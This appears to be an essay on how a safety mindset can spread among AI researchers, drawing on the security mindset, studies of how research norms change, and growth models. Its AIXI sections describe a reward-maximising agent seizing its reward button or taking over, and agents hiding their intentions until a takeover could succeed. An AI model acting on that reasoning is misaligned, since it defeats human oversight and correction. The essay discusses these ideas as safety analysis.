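# Fostering a safety mindset among AI researchers: how slowly research norms change and what education can do in advance

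## What a safety mindset is

A safety mindset is the habit of asking, unprompted, how one's own design could fail or cause harm, and then acting to prevent it. Some people worried about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) believe that most AI researchers lack this habit, that a research community needs decades to acquire it, and that universities should therefore start teaching it well before AI systems become dangerous. Whether AI researchers can acquire the habit, how long that takes, and whether teaching can speed it up all depend on what exactly has to change. A course can make students better at finding flaws without affecting whether they look for any after the exam.

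### Skill, attitude and habit

A safety mindset consists of a skill, an attitude and a habit, and a researcher can have any one of them without the others. The skill is working out how a design might fail, the attitude is caring whether it does, and the habit is looking for ways it might fail without being asked.

Education researchers make much the same distinctions under other names. *Why Dispositions Matter for the Workforce in Turbulent, Uncertain Times* (Dede and Etemadi, 2021) contrasts an ability, which can go unused indefinitely, with a disposition, the tendency to use it. Someone who has the ability must still notice an occasion for it and feel inclined to follow through. The paper describes warehouse managers who handle supply logistics well but struggle to make the same kinds of decisions about staff.

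Researchers may be worse at noticing problems than at analyzing them. David Perkins, who studied thinking at Harvard's Project Zero, named a lack of alertness as the biggest obstacle to good thinking, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What makes a thinker* (2011). People let small anomalies pass, or failed to see that the other side of a case was missing. A university news item about reasoning in general is weak evidence about machine learning engineers. But if the same holds for them, a course in failure analysis would mostly strengthen a skill that was already adequate.

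### The security mindset

The best-known relative of the safety mindset is the security mindset, in which designers of computer systems assume that a clever opponent is looking for flaws. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier illustrated it with SmartWater, a liquid containing an identifier unique to its owner. The owner paints it on valuables so that the police can prove whose they are if they are stolen. When Schneier first read about it, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police. SmartWater proves ownership only if nobody paints it on things they don't own, and nothing about the liquid prevents that.

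His other examples are similar. A toy company sold ant farms with a card on which the buyer wrote an address, and live ants arrived by post. A friend of Schneier's was amazed that one could get ants in the mail, while Schneier was amazed that the company would send a tube of them to anyone he named. A student collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and wondered who else could have collected it that way. Schneier holds that good security professionals cannot stop thinking like this, and notice how they might shoplift whenever they enter a shop. He also thinks this habit is harder to teach than technical knowledge, a claim that can be tested against later evidence on courses.

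Part of what Schneier describes is adversarial thinking, the teachable skill of analysing a system from the viewpoint of someone who wants to misuse it. But the mindset involves more than inventing attacks. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, discussed Schneier's essay in CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008) and pointed out that misdirected ants do no obvious damage. Security people dislike the loophole anyway. Felten's own example was companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements. A designer could have avoided this by working out in advance what might arrive at that address, or by refusing to leave a known oddity in place, which takes no foresight. Felten preferred the refusal because it does not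 depend on being cleverer than everyone else.

In *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues found no common definition of the term in use, and interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset. They sorted the answers into monitoring for anomalies, investigating them for flaws, and evaluating whether a flaw matters in its wider setting. Monitoring seems to match the habit, and investigating the skill. Evaluating is a useful addition because someone who treats every flaw as equally urgent is not much help to a design team. Participants also reported that the mindset strained their mental health, caused friction at work and damaged personal relationships. Because the researchers chose people who already believed they had the mindset, the study gives a good picture of how such people see themselves but cannot establish that they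 find more flaws than their colleagues do.

Several readers of Schneier's post objected that all this describes good engineering. One cited Henry Petroski's book *To Engineer Is Human*, which treats foreseeing failure as central to an engineer's work. Another reader answered that engineers mostly study failures that nobody planned, such as a side wind too strong for a building, whereas security people study failures that someone has arranged. A programmer commenting on Felten's post argued that, over a few billion events, chance produces failures harder to foresee than any a human opponent would devise. He said he models accidents as deliberate attacks because that is the best way to do the job.

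### From attackers to optimisers

A calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly settles that dispute. It appears in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security expert and a philanthropist. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10^2400 different inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. A random input then has about one chance in 10^2300 of doing so. Even at a billion random inputs a second, the program would almost certainly not receive a bad one before the universe ended. But an attacker who understands the program can find one almost directly. So the programmer who commented on Felten's post was right about his own busy systems, where dangerous states are common enough to occur by chance, but wrong in general.

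Yudkowsky's expert also concludes that the problem is hard because of optimisation, meaning any process that systematically selects for unusual states. A hostile human is only one source of optimisation. A powerful AI system searching for ways to score well on its objective would be another, which is why the security mindset carries over to AI.

He also describes people who cannot take the step. One is the amateur who invents the cipher known as Fast XOR. It repeats a password along the length of a message and combines the two, bit by bit, with the operation XOR (exclusive or). If $p$ is the message, $k$ the repeated password and $c$ the result, then

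$$c = p \oplus k \quad\text{and therefore}\quad k = c \oplus p .$$

Anyone who can guess part of the message, such as a standard greeting, can recover the matching part of the password and, because the password repeats, use it to decrypt other parts of the message. Yet when someone asks the inventor what could go wrong, he may say that users who forget their password will lose their data forever because the encryption is too strong. He has considered only failures that make the design look good. Intelligent people can make this mistake too. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the widely used encryption program PGP, has said that he devised what he thought was a brilliant cipher in college in the early 1970s, and years later found it in textbooks as a simple homework exercise in code-breaking.

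Yudkowsky places two levels above these "happy innocents". The first, ordinary paranoia, means imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer at this level who fears theft of the users' password file encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. The second level is the deeper skill of removing the assumption that the defence rests on. The system can store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse, so a stolen file doesn't reveal the passwords. In Yudkowsky's parallel for AI, a colleague doubted that an AI system could improve itself dangerously fast while running overnight. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should need to guess, because the system should measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked it.

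The standard worked example in AI is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. No computer can run it exactly, but it is precise enough for people to argue about what it would do. Hutter, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), gives it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

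In each cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$, until its lifetime ends at cycle $m$. It considers every program $q$ that could have produced its experience so far when run on the universal computer $U$, and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward. The agent maximises only the rewards in the square bracket, and the formula has no term for the task or the people who set it.

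*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes programmers who press a button to reward AIXI whenever it does something they like. AIXI would get more reward by controlling the button than by working out what the programmers want. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the reasoning in more detail. One of the programs that AIXI weighs describes a world in which reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That description is true, so AIXI will probably come to give it the most weight as evidence accumulates. If some course of action would let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI would find it and carry it out. The paper treats this as correct behaviour for a reward maximiser rather than a malfunction.

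Suppose, for illustration, that the maximum reward is 1 per cycle, that contented programmers give the agent 0.9 on average, and that a failed takeover ends all future reward. If the agent has a long future ahead, seizing the button is the better choice only when the chance of success exceeds 90 per cent. Below that, the agent does better to work honestly and wait, so good behaviour from a weak agent is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about trained agents that maximise reward, which would have reason to hide their intentions until they had a workable plan.

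Hutter's own writings don't fit well with the story safety researchers sometimes tell about AIXI, in which its inventor overlooked the flaw and needed others to point it out. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites two pages of his 2005 book on the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it. In 2012 he listed the same possibility among the questions to study before releasing an AIXI robot into society. He guessed, though, that AIXI would probably not tamper with its reward system in the way people take drugs, since an early death would reduce its long-term reward. By 2021 he had put his name to the argument that AIXI would seize control. AIXI is therefore a weak example of a designer who missed a flaw, but a much better example of a flaw that a reader can find in a specification before anyone has built the system.

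The proposed fixes also show the difference between blocking attacks and removing assumptions. *Embedded Agency* describes how a reward-maximising agent keeps working against each barrier put in its way. According to the paper, the problem disappears for an agent that judges outcomes with its current estimate of a utility function instead of predicting a reward signal, because such an agent gains nothing by seizing the signal. This may move the difficulty elsewhere, since *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* considers an agent that values human happiness and alters humans so that they express more of it. Cohen and colleagues propose a different fix, in which the agent is in a sealed room with an operator and cares only about reward that arrives before the door opens, so power over the outside world is of no use to it.

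### Where AI differs from computer security

AI developers have some control over whether they face an adversary, unlike a bank guarding against burglars, because the possible adversary is the system they are building. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, in which it will exploit any error in how the reward is specified, for instance by tampering with the sensor that counts the score in a board game. If the designers specify the objective correctly, the system is not an adversary. Yudkowsky therefore focuses mainly on never running a search that would do harm if it succeeded, and treats containment as a second line of defence.

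Testing also works differently in AI than in cryptography. Cryptographers publish a cipher and let rivals attack it for years. If it survives, that is evidence of its security, because a cipher works the same way whether or not it is being tested. *Embedded Agency* raises the possibility that an agent that understands its situation might behave as intended throughout training and then act differently after release. AI developers can still learn a good deal from outside attacks on their systems, but withstanding those attacks is weaker evidence for such an agent than for a cipher.

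Human attackers and defenders are roughly equal in strength. Yudkowsky holds that if a mind outclassed its designers as people outclass mice, nobody could know that a defence against it was sound, so he wants to avoid the contest altogether. Someone who expects AI systems to stay within reach of human scrutiny can reject that position and keep the rest of the argument. A safety mindset also has to cover failures in which the system is not working against anyone, such as when a model gives a wrong answer on unfamiliar data or a user turns a sound model to a bad purpose.

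### Culture, climate, ethics and caution

A mindset belongs to a person, while safety culture consists of the values, assumptions and practices bearing on safety that an organisation or profession shares. The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. Safety climate is what members of a group say at a given time about how much safety counts there. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a study from the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, compares climate to a mood and culture to a personality, which lasts longer and is harder to change. The agency's own survey has 48 questions, and the study describes the limits of such surveys. A neutral answer can mean that respondents are unsure, that the question does not fit their work, or that they would rather not say. An organisation with a strong safety culture can run safely even if few of its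 members are gifted at finding faults, and someone with that gift can achieve little where nobody wants to hear about faults.

A norm is a rule that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who break it. A safety norm can exist without a safety mindset. If every paper in a field must include a paragraph on risks, researchers will write one whether or not they think it is useful. Norms depend heavily on gatekeepers, the people who decide on hiring, funding, publication and teaching.

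The average view in a field can shift in two ways. In a cohort effect, newcomers with different views replace people who leave. In a period effect, people of all ages change their minds at about the same time, perhaps after an accident. Because careers are long, the claim that a safety mindset needs decades to spread is most plausible if it spreads mainly through cohort effects.

Research ethics overlaps with the safety mindset less than one might expect. Research ethics training, which many publicly funded trainees must take, covers the responsible conduct of research, including consent from human subjects, honest data and fair credit. A researcher could follow all of it and still build an agent with a strong incentive to seize its own reward channel. Students also learn from how their seniors behave, and this hidden curriculum may contradict the course. It is also hard to judge whether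 any course works. If its graduates are more alert to failure than their peers, the cause may be a selection effect, in which students who were already alert were the ones who signed up.

A safety mindset involves finding out where the risk lies, whereas caution is a preference for taking less risk and doesn't require that knowledge. A laboratory with a safety mindset might release one system immediately and scrap another after finding that it rested on a false assumption, while a cautious one might delay both by three months without examining either.

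### Hard cases

A skilled attacker who does not care about harm has the skill and the habit but lacks the attitude. This person does not have a safety mindset, because the definition requires acting to prevent the failure. Schneier drew a similar distinction when a reader asked about the likeness between the security mindset and the criminal one. He replied that the similarities run deep and that the difference lies in what one does with the flaw. Such an attacker can still be useful to AI companies, which pay people to attack their models before release. For that job, the employer can supply the purpose and hire someone for the skill and the habit. But the arrangement covers only the work in the contract, which is a reason to want the attitude in the people who design the system.

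A researcher can also worry about safety without being able to find flaws, and this is probably more common than the reverse. Yudkowsky's example is Mad-Eye Moody from the Harry Potter books, who fills a room with devices for detecting dark magic and still ends up locked in a trunk while an impostor takes his place. This kind of worry leads people to put effort into more of the same precaution. The one thing such a researcher can do well is ask someone more skilled and listen. A survey that asks AI researchers how concerned they are about risk measures only their attitude, so a rise in concern would not by itself mean that a safety mindset was spreading.

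A team that completes a safety checklist without thinking has no safety mindset under this definition, because somebody else asked the questions. It may still build a safer system than a thoughtful team with no checklist. Felten's advice to routinely remove harmless-looking oddities works because people don't have to be clever to follow it. The developers of the operating system OpenBSD apply a similar rule when they treat any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole. But a checklist covers only the failures its author foresaw. The thoughtful team has the advantage when something odd happens that no item mentions, which will happen often in a field where the systems change every few months.

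The last case is the most awkward for anyone who wants every AI researcher to have the mindset. Much AI research relates to a finished system roughly as mortar research relates to a bridge. Mortar affects whether bridges stand, but a mortar chemist who asks "how might this bridge fall down?" has no bridge to examine. Similarly, someone who devises a slightly faster training algorithm may sincerely consider the question and find nothing to say about catastrophe.

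Distance from application does not fully excuse researchers from thinking about safety. AIXI was further from a working machine than most papers, yet its central problem was visible in the formula. For a typical algorithm paper, though, it is more fitting to ask only under what conditions the method stops working and whether the people who build on it would know. Asking this takes the attitude and the habit, but only ordinary research skill. A mortar chemist can likewise say that a mix loses strength in frost. Judging whether the whole bridge will stand is the job of whoever assembles it, and few AI researchers have that job.

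## How norms form in a research community and why they change slowly

Some research norms need almost no enforcement. Life scientists usually list the head of the laboratory last among a paper's authors, and the junior researcher who did most of the work first. A laboratory head who ignored this convention would mostly confuse readers about her own role, so she has good reason to follow it even when nobody is watching. The convention is reliable enough that Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used it in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* to identify who was leading each line of research. By contrast, asking under what conditions a method stops working takes little special talent but does take time, and few researchers will keep asking if nobody around them expects it.

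A norm of looking for failures lacks this advantage. Looking for failures takes time on every project, and a researcher who skips it saves that time without confusing anyone. The norm lasts only if supervisors, reviewers or employers notice and mind when researchers ignore it. So the speed of change depends heavily on what those people care about and how they came to care about it.

### How a field passes on its habits

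Doctoral students learn which questions to ask about an experiment largely by watching which ones their supervisor asks. A student whose supervisor never asks how a system might cause harm is unlikely to ask either, and may be supervising other students in the same way ten years later.

Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946 to see which ones built on recent ideas. Younger researchers did so more often. But the papers most likely to try newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author, which suggests that senior researchers often help junior ones try new ideas. This is only mildly encouraging for safety, because a new laboratory technique can make a paper easier to publish, while a search for failures may well not.

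Gatekeepers also tend to choose people who resemble them, even if they aren't hostile to safety. A hiring committee whose members all built their reputations by beating benchmarks will probably judge candidates by their benchmark results. Someone who spent half a year finding out why a model failed will have fewer of those. The committee also affects many people it never interviews, because students can anticipate its preferences and choose their projects accordingly.

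Curricula lag for more mundane reasons. Somebody has to write the teaching material, lecturers have to learn it and make room for it, and the first students to take the course then need years to become researchers. Machine learning researchers pick up much of their craft from recent papers and shared code, so an outdated textbook probably does less damage than it would in civil engineering, and adding a chapter on failure would probably help less too.

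### Private worry and public silence

A norm can also survive after most people have stopped believing in it. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a norm but think most of the others accept it. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. On average, the students rated themselves as less comfortable. Presumably they had judged their peers by their behavior at parties, where everyone was hiding the same discomfort.

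Something similar could happen among AI researchers. Someone who starts to worry about advanced AI may keep quiet because the subject sounds like science fiction, or because colleagues could take the concern as an attack on work they care about. Even raising it over lunch can seem rude. Each person's silence gives everyone else a little more reason to think nobody is worried.

Another possible explanation for the silence is that many researchers have no private worry to hide. People often learn from their colleagues which moral questions belong to their job, so a researcher whose colleagues never mention catastrophic failure may never have thought about it. If researchers are hiding their concern, publishing a survey or a letter with many respected signatories could change the norm within months, but if they have no concern to hide, an accurate survey would only confirm that indifference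 is normal. Telling these apart requires asking researchers both how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are. A large gap between the answers would count against the claim that change must take decades, since nobody would need to be retrained or replaced.

### Whether opponents have to die first

The physicist Max Planck famously took the opposite view, writing that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" with it. If he was right, safety advocates should spend little effort on established researchers and concentrate on students.

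Planck's own experience gives weak support to his claim that new scientific ideas prevail because their opponents die. He was describing the reception of his early work on the second law of thermodynamics, which by his account was generally accepted not much more than ten years after his first failed attempts to win recognition. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposing school, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work on entropy helped persuade physicists, was fourteen years older.

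Later researchers tested Planck's claim on other theories. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution after *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. The great majority of those who came to accept the theory had done so by 1869, and their age had no bearing on how quickly they did. The small minority who held out after 1869 were, on average, almost ten years older than the others. Planck's description therefore fits the last resisters, but by then the theory was already widely accepted. Diamond's *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980) examined economic historians' acceptance of cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics in the study of history. Year of birth explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance.

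In geology, however, the first scientists to accept a major new theory tended to be older. Peter Messeri followed 96 North American earth scientists through the 1960s, when their field came to accept that large plates of the earth's crust move. Until 1966 most geologists regarded the idea as close to heresy. The few who had adopted it by 1963 had careers nineteen years longer, on average, than those who had not. After discoveries in 1966 and 1967 made the evidence hard to resist, the gap narrowed and then reversed. Similarly, the first French chemists to accept Lavoisier's theory of oxygen were middle-aged men close to him, and young chemists became more willing than their elders to accept it only once it was gaining acceptance.

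Messeri's explanation is that an established scientist can safely hold an unpopular view and a junior one often can't. If that also holds for safety, students are badly placed to be the first to change, because a graduate who brings new habits to a sceptical laboratory still has a reputation to make.

These studies cover only theories that were eventually accepted. They leave out ideas that senior scientists successfully suppressed, so they probably understate how much senior scientists obstruct new ideas. It is also unclear how closely accepting a theory resembles accepting a norm. Magnetic surveys of the sea floor gave geologists evidence that was very hard to explain away, but a researcher can agree with every factual claim about how AI systems fail and still think that looking for failures is someone else's job.

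### What changed when eminent scientists died

Azoulay and colleagues tested Planck's claim more directly by looking at fields that had suddenly lost a leader. They started with 12,935 elite American life scientists and picked out the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each one, they took the papers on which the scientist was last author in the final five years of life and used an algorithm to find other papers with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords. They treated each of the resulting 3,076 clusters as a small subfield. They also built 31,142 clusters in the same way around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive, so they could compare how publication changed after a death with how it changed over the same years in subfields without one.

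Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, and total output barely changed. The two groups had similar trends before the deaths, and the effects grew over the following years, so a temporary disruption is an unlikely explanation. The additional papers were unusually influential. The number of outsiders' papers among the most cited 1 per cent of their year rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter stayed flat or fell slightly.

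This supports half of what Planck wrote. The death of a leader did make room for others, but the growth came mainly from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the leader's established rivals there. Most of these newcomers were already established elsewhere, so they were not a new generation. Their total output did not rise, which means they had moved effort from other topics.

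The study's main limitation as evidence about norms is that it counts papers and tracks their subject matter but doesn't measure how people behaved in the laboratory. Outsiders could bring newer ideas into a subfield and still treat data, credit and risk as their predecessors had. They don't seem to have overturned much of the science either, since they worked on the subfield's mainstream questions and a measure of disruption showed no radical break. The study also can't show whether any of the dead scientist's allies changed their minds.

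Azoulay and colleagues found that the loss of a leading figure in biology opened room for outsiders, but they are wary of extending this result to industrial research. They also expect insiders to succeed other insiders wherever research needs expensive, specialised equipment. Work on the largest AI models is industrial and depends on expensive computing clusters, so the loss of a leading figure there may open less room for outsiders than in biology.

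### Telling newcomers from converts

Planck's claim treats new people and new opinions as alternatives, but most fields have some of each. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, show how to measure the two separately. Their subject is English-language fiction, which has the advantage that novels usually have one author, and their method comes from evolutionary biology. It splits any change in a group's average into the parts due to people arriving, people leaving, and people who stay and change:

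$$R\,\Delta\bar\phi = i(\bar\phi_I-\bar\phi) - e(\bar\phi_E-\bar\phi) + r\bar\delta$$

Here $\bar\phi$ is the average at the start, $\Delta\bar\phi$ is its change, and $R$ is the size of the group at the end divided by its size at the start. The rates $i$, $e$ and $r$ are the numbers of people who enter, exit and remain, each divided by the starting size. The averages among those who enter and exit are $\bar\phi_I$ and $\bar\phi_E$ respectively, and $\bar\delta$ is the average change among those who remain.

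Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers routinely look for failures. Over the next five years, 10 people leave, one of whom has the habit. Another 30 arrive, 12 of them with the habit, and 9 of the 90 who stayed take it up. The field now has 120 members, 40 of whom have the habit, so the share has risen from 20 to 33 per cent. With $R = 1.2$, the left side of the equation is 0.16. Arrivals contribute $0.3 \times (0.4 - 0.2) = 0.06$, departures contribute 0.01, and changes of mind contribute $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Over half of the shift came from people who stayed. Working this out requires records of the same individuals over time, because two surveys would give only the overall shares of 20 and 33 per cent.

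Sobchuk and Beheim applied the equation to novels published between 1850 and 1940. They started from 23,162 works by 6,177 authors, used software to sort the vocabulary into 200 topics, and tracked each author's use of every topic in five-year steps. On average, new authors arriving accounted for 38.4 per cent of the change in a topic, authors leaving for 18.5 per cent, and authors changing their own subjects for 43 per cent. Departures accounted for less than arrivals because writers tend to start at similar ages but stop at very different ones, which spreads their exits over decades.

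Topics varied widely around these averages. War became much more common in fiction around the First World War, mostly because established authors of all ages turned to it, a clear period effect. Stories of trappers and the American frontier arrived with one generation of writers around 1900 and faded as that generation stopped publishing. This cohort effect lasted about forty years.

Sobchuk and Beheim suggest that feedback helps explain why people change their ways in some cases and not in others. Beheim had earlier found that a popular opening spread among professional players of the board game Go mainly because existing players switched to it, with very little contribution from generational turnover. A Go player with a bad opening starts losing games, whereas a novelist can ignore bad reviews for a lifetime. Sobchuk and Beheim guess that science lies somewhere in between.

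In AI research, some habits may well spread quickly and others slowly. When a training method gives better results, researchers of any age soon notice and copy it. Looking for rare and severe failures seldom has a visible benefit, because success means that nothing happened. Safety habits will therefore probably spread more as frontier stories did, with a new generation, unless an accident changes AI research the way the war changed fiction.

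### How large a minority has to be

Replacement and persuasion can also work together. If newcomers who share a habit can persuade everyone else once there are enough of them, the field's norm can change before they are a majority.

In experiments published in 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues looked for the point at which a minority becomes large enough to change a group's norm. They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, pairs of players saw a picture of a face and each player proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. When the confederates made up clearly less than a quarter of the group, the group kept the old name. When they made up about a quarter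 or more, most of the others switched. In one comparison, a single additional confederate was enough to change the outcome.

A quarter of the group can be enough to change a convention because people react to their recent encounters. By chance, some players meet several confederates in a row and conclude that the convention is changing. Once they switch, their next partners meet even more people using the new name.

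A safety norm is harder to spread in this way. In the experiment both names were equally good, and a player cared only about matching. Suppose instead that matching is worth $b$ and that following the new norm costs an additional $c$ every time. If someone expects a share $p$ of partners to follow the new norm, switching pays when

$$pb - c > (1-p)b, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\tfrac{c}{b}\right).$$

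If switching carries no extra penalty, a player switches after seeing the new name in more than half of recent encounters. When a quarter of the players are committed to the new name, lucky runs of encounters can push others past that threshold. If the penalty is half the value of matching, a player has to see the new name in more than three quarters of recent encounters, and such runs are far rarer. If the penalty equals or exceeds the value of matching, the player never switches, however common the new name is.

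Even a quarter is probably too low a threshold for a safety norm that takes extra effort, such as failure analysis, unless reviewers and employers change the incentives by rejecting work that lacks it. Researchers' incentives to do failure analysis depend only partly on whether others do it. Two players who use different names both lose, but a researcher who skips failure analysis can work well alongside one who doesn't, and may publish first. The confederates were also far more committed than the graduates of any course are likely to be, since they never wavered and had no career at stake.

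### How long replacement takes

A quarter is still a useful target for a calculation, because it is about the smallest share that anyone could hope would be enough. Suppose that a field has $N$ members, grows at a rate $g$ and loses members at a rate $d$. Each year it must take in $(g+d)N$ people, some to replace those who leave and the rest to provide the growth. If a share $s$ of entrants has the habit because of training, then the trained share $x$ of the whole field changes according to

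$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (g+d)(s-x).$$

If the first trained entrants arrive in year $L$, the solution for later years is

$$x(t) = s\left(1-e^{-(g+d)(t-L)}\right).$$

The trained share approaches $s$ without exceeding it. Growth speeds this up as much as departures do, since both increase the proportion of newcomers.

For AI, $g$ is the hardest input to estimate because nobody keeps a register of AI researchers. Conference submissions give a rough idea. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 3,240 papers in 2017 and 21,575 in 2025. That is growth of about 27 per cent a year, or 24 per cent as the continuous rate the formula needs. The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly, because many now submit more papers than they used to. A rate of 10 per cent is a reasonable cautious alternative.

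The table shows how many years pass before a quarter of the field has the habit, assuming the first trained researchers arrive six years after teaching starts.

| Growth per year | Losses per year | If half of entrants have the habit | If 30 per cent do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 29 | 66 |
| 10% | 5% | 11 | 18 |
| 20% | 5% | 9 | 13 |
| 24% | 5% | 8 | 12 |

The change would therefore take decades in a field that isn't growing, but much less time in one growing as fast as AI research has been. When half of entrants have the habit, the exact growth rate makes little difference within the plausible range for AI, because most of the wait is the six years before any trained person enters the field. If universities cut that delay to two years by teaching doctoral students close to graduation, the wait at 20 per cent growth would fall from about nine years to about five. In a field without growth,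 it would fall only from 29 years to 25.

The results depend more on $s$, which must be the share of entrants who have the habit, not the share who took a course. If three quarters of entrants take the course and a third of them acquire the habit, $s$ is 0.25, and the share of researchers with the habit never quite reaches a quarter, however fast the field grows. A course for computing undergraduates would also miss most of the many people who enter AI from physics, mathematics or ordinary software work.

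People can lose a habit after they arrive as well. If trained researchers drop it at a rate $f$, the ceiling falls from $s$ to

$$\frac{s(g+d)}{g+d+f}.$$

If half of entrants are trained and 10 per cent of trained researchers forget their training each year, the share who retain it can't exceed about 36 per cent in a field that grows by 20 per cent a year and loses 5 per cent of its members. In the field without growth, the limit is under 12 per cent. Rapid growth can therefore offset much of the forgetting while it lasts, but growth of 20 per cent a year can't last long, since it would make a field more than five times as large in nine years. Laboratories may also hire fewer junior researchers if AI systems take over much of their work, and fewer newly trained people would then enter the field just when they were supposed to change it.

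The model leaves out everyone who changes their mind without being replaced. They accounted for 43 per cent of the change in the fiction data, so the true times could be much shorter for a norm that people find attractive, though they could be longer for one that most people find a nuisance.

### Why gatekeepers change later than everyone else

Headcount also overstates how much influence new people have. Suppose it takes ten years in a field to become a gatekeeper. Today's gatekeepers were all in the field ten years ago, so if trained and untrained people leave at the same rate, the trained share of gatekeepers today equals the trained share of the whole field ten years ago. In a field growing at 20 per cent where half of entrants are trained, it takes about nine years for a quarter of members to have the habit and about nineteen for a quarter of gatekeepers to have it. Without growth, it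 takes 39 years for a quarter of gatekeepers to have it.

When a field grows by 20 per cent a year and loses 5 per cent of its members a year, only about 8 per cent of members have been in it for ten years or more, compared with 74 per cent in the field without growth. Unless the growing field promotes people earlier, this small group still decides who gets hired and which projects get computing time.

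Some gatekeeping roles change hands faster than others. A conference with more than 20,000 submissions needs so many reviewers that it has to recruit junior researchers, while control of budgets and hiring probably passes to new people more slowly. Formal control may also matter less than one would expect. Of the 452 scientists whose deaths Azoulay and colleagues studied, only three had sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of their field, in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. Outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own field. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13 per cent after the death of one of the more cited scientists, and by 4 per cent after the death of one of the less cited.

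A leading scientist's death did not always lead to more work by outsiders. Among the more cited scientists, outsiders' papers rose by about 14 per cent where few or none of the dead scientist's collaborators had sat on those grant panels, and apparently did not rise where more of them had. The second estimate comes from a small number of subfields and is imprecise, but two other measures of the collaborators' influence, the number of editorials they wrote and their share of the subfield's grants, show the same pattern. Replacing one leader may therefore achieve little if the leader's collaborators still control the funding.

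Newcomers who eventually reach these positions may use them the same way. In the American Economic Association's summary of the study, Azoulay said that "the blocked contributors of today will be those doing the blocking tomorrow." Someone who learned at twenty to look for failures, then spent fifteen years earning promotion for other things, may have lost most of the habit by the time it could influence a hiring decision.

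The ten-year lag assumes that gatekeepers keep the views they arrived with. Some senior geologists changed theirs, accepting moving plates years before most of their juniors. But their support did not persuade most geologists, who held out until the discoveries of 1966 and 1967. If equally strong evidence persuaded senior AI researchers that looking for failures was part of their job, they could start asking job candidates about it that same year, without waiting for anyone to graduate.

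## How long other technical fields took to adopt safety norms

Several other fields have already tried to adopt safety norms, and how long they took gives a rough check on the claim that AI research will need decades. The answer depends on what counts as adoption, since most researchers may ignore a binding rule for years, or follow it only because someone checks. It therefore helps to measure the time from the first serious warning to each of three points: when somebody with authority writes a binding rule, when most people in the field follow it, and when they would follow it even if nobody were checking.

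The last of these is by far the hardest to measure. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, whose theory underlies the account of culture in the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), distinguished an organisation's visible artefacts and stated values from the assumptions its members share. Members take these assumptions so much for granted that they can't readily put them into words. Artefacts are the easiest to change and assumptions the hardest. A rule book is an artefact that carries a date, but an attitude that survives without enforcement is closer to an assumption, and questionnaires measure it only superficially. Many people also don't answer them; 37 per cent replied when the US Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its own safety staff in 2023.

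### Research on human subjects

In August 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 German doctors and officials, most of them for experiments on prisoners. The judgment included ten principles for research on people, now called the Nuremberg Code, and the first was that subjects must consent voluntarily. But nobody was responsible for enforcing the code, and many American researchers thought it was meant for Nazis. The US Public Health Service had been studying untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, since 1932, and it continued for 25 years after the judgment, until a journalist exposed the study in 1972.

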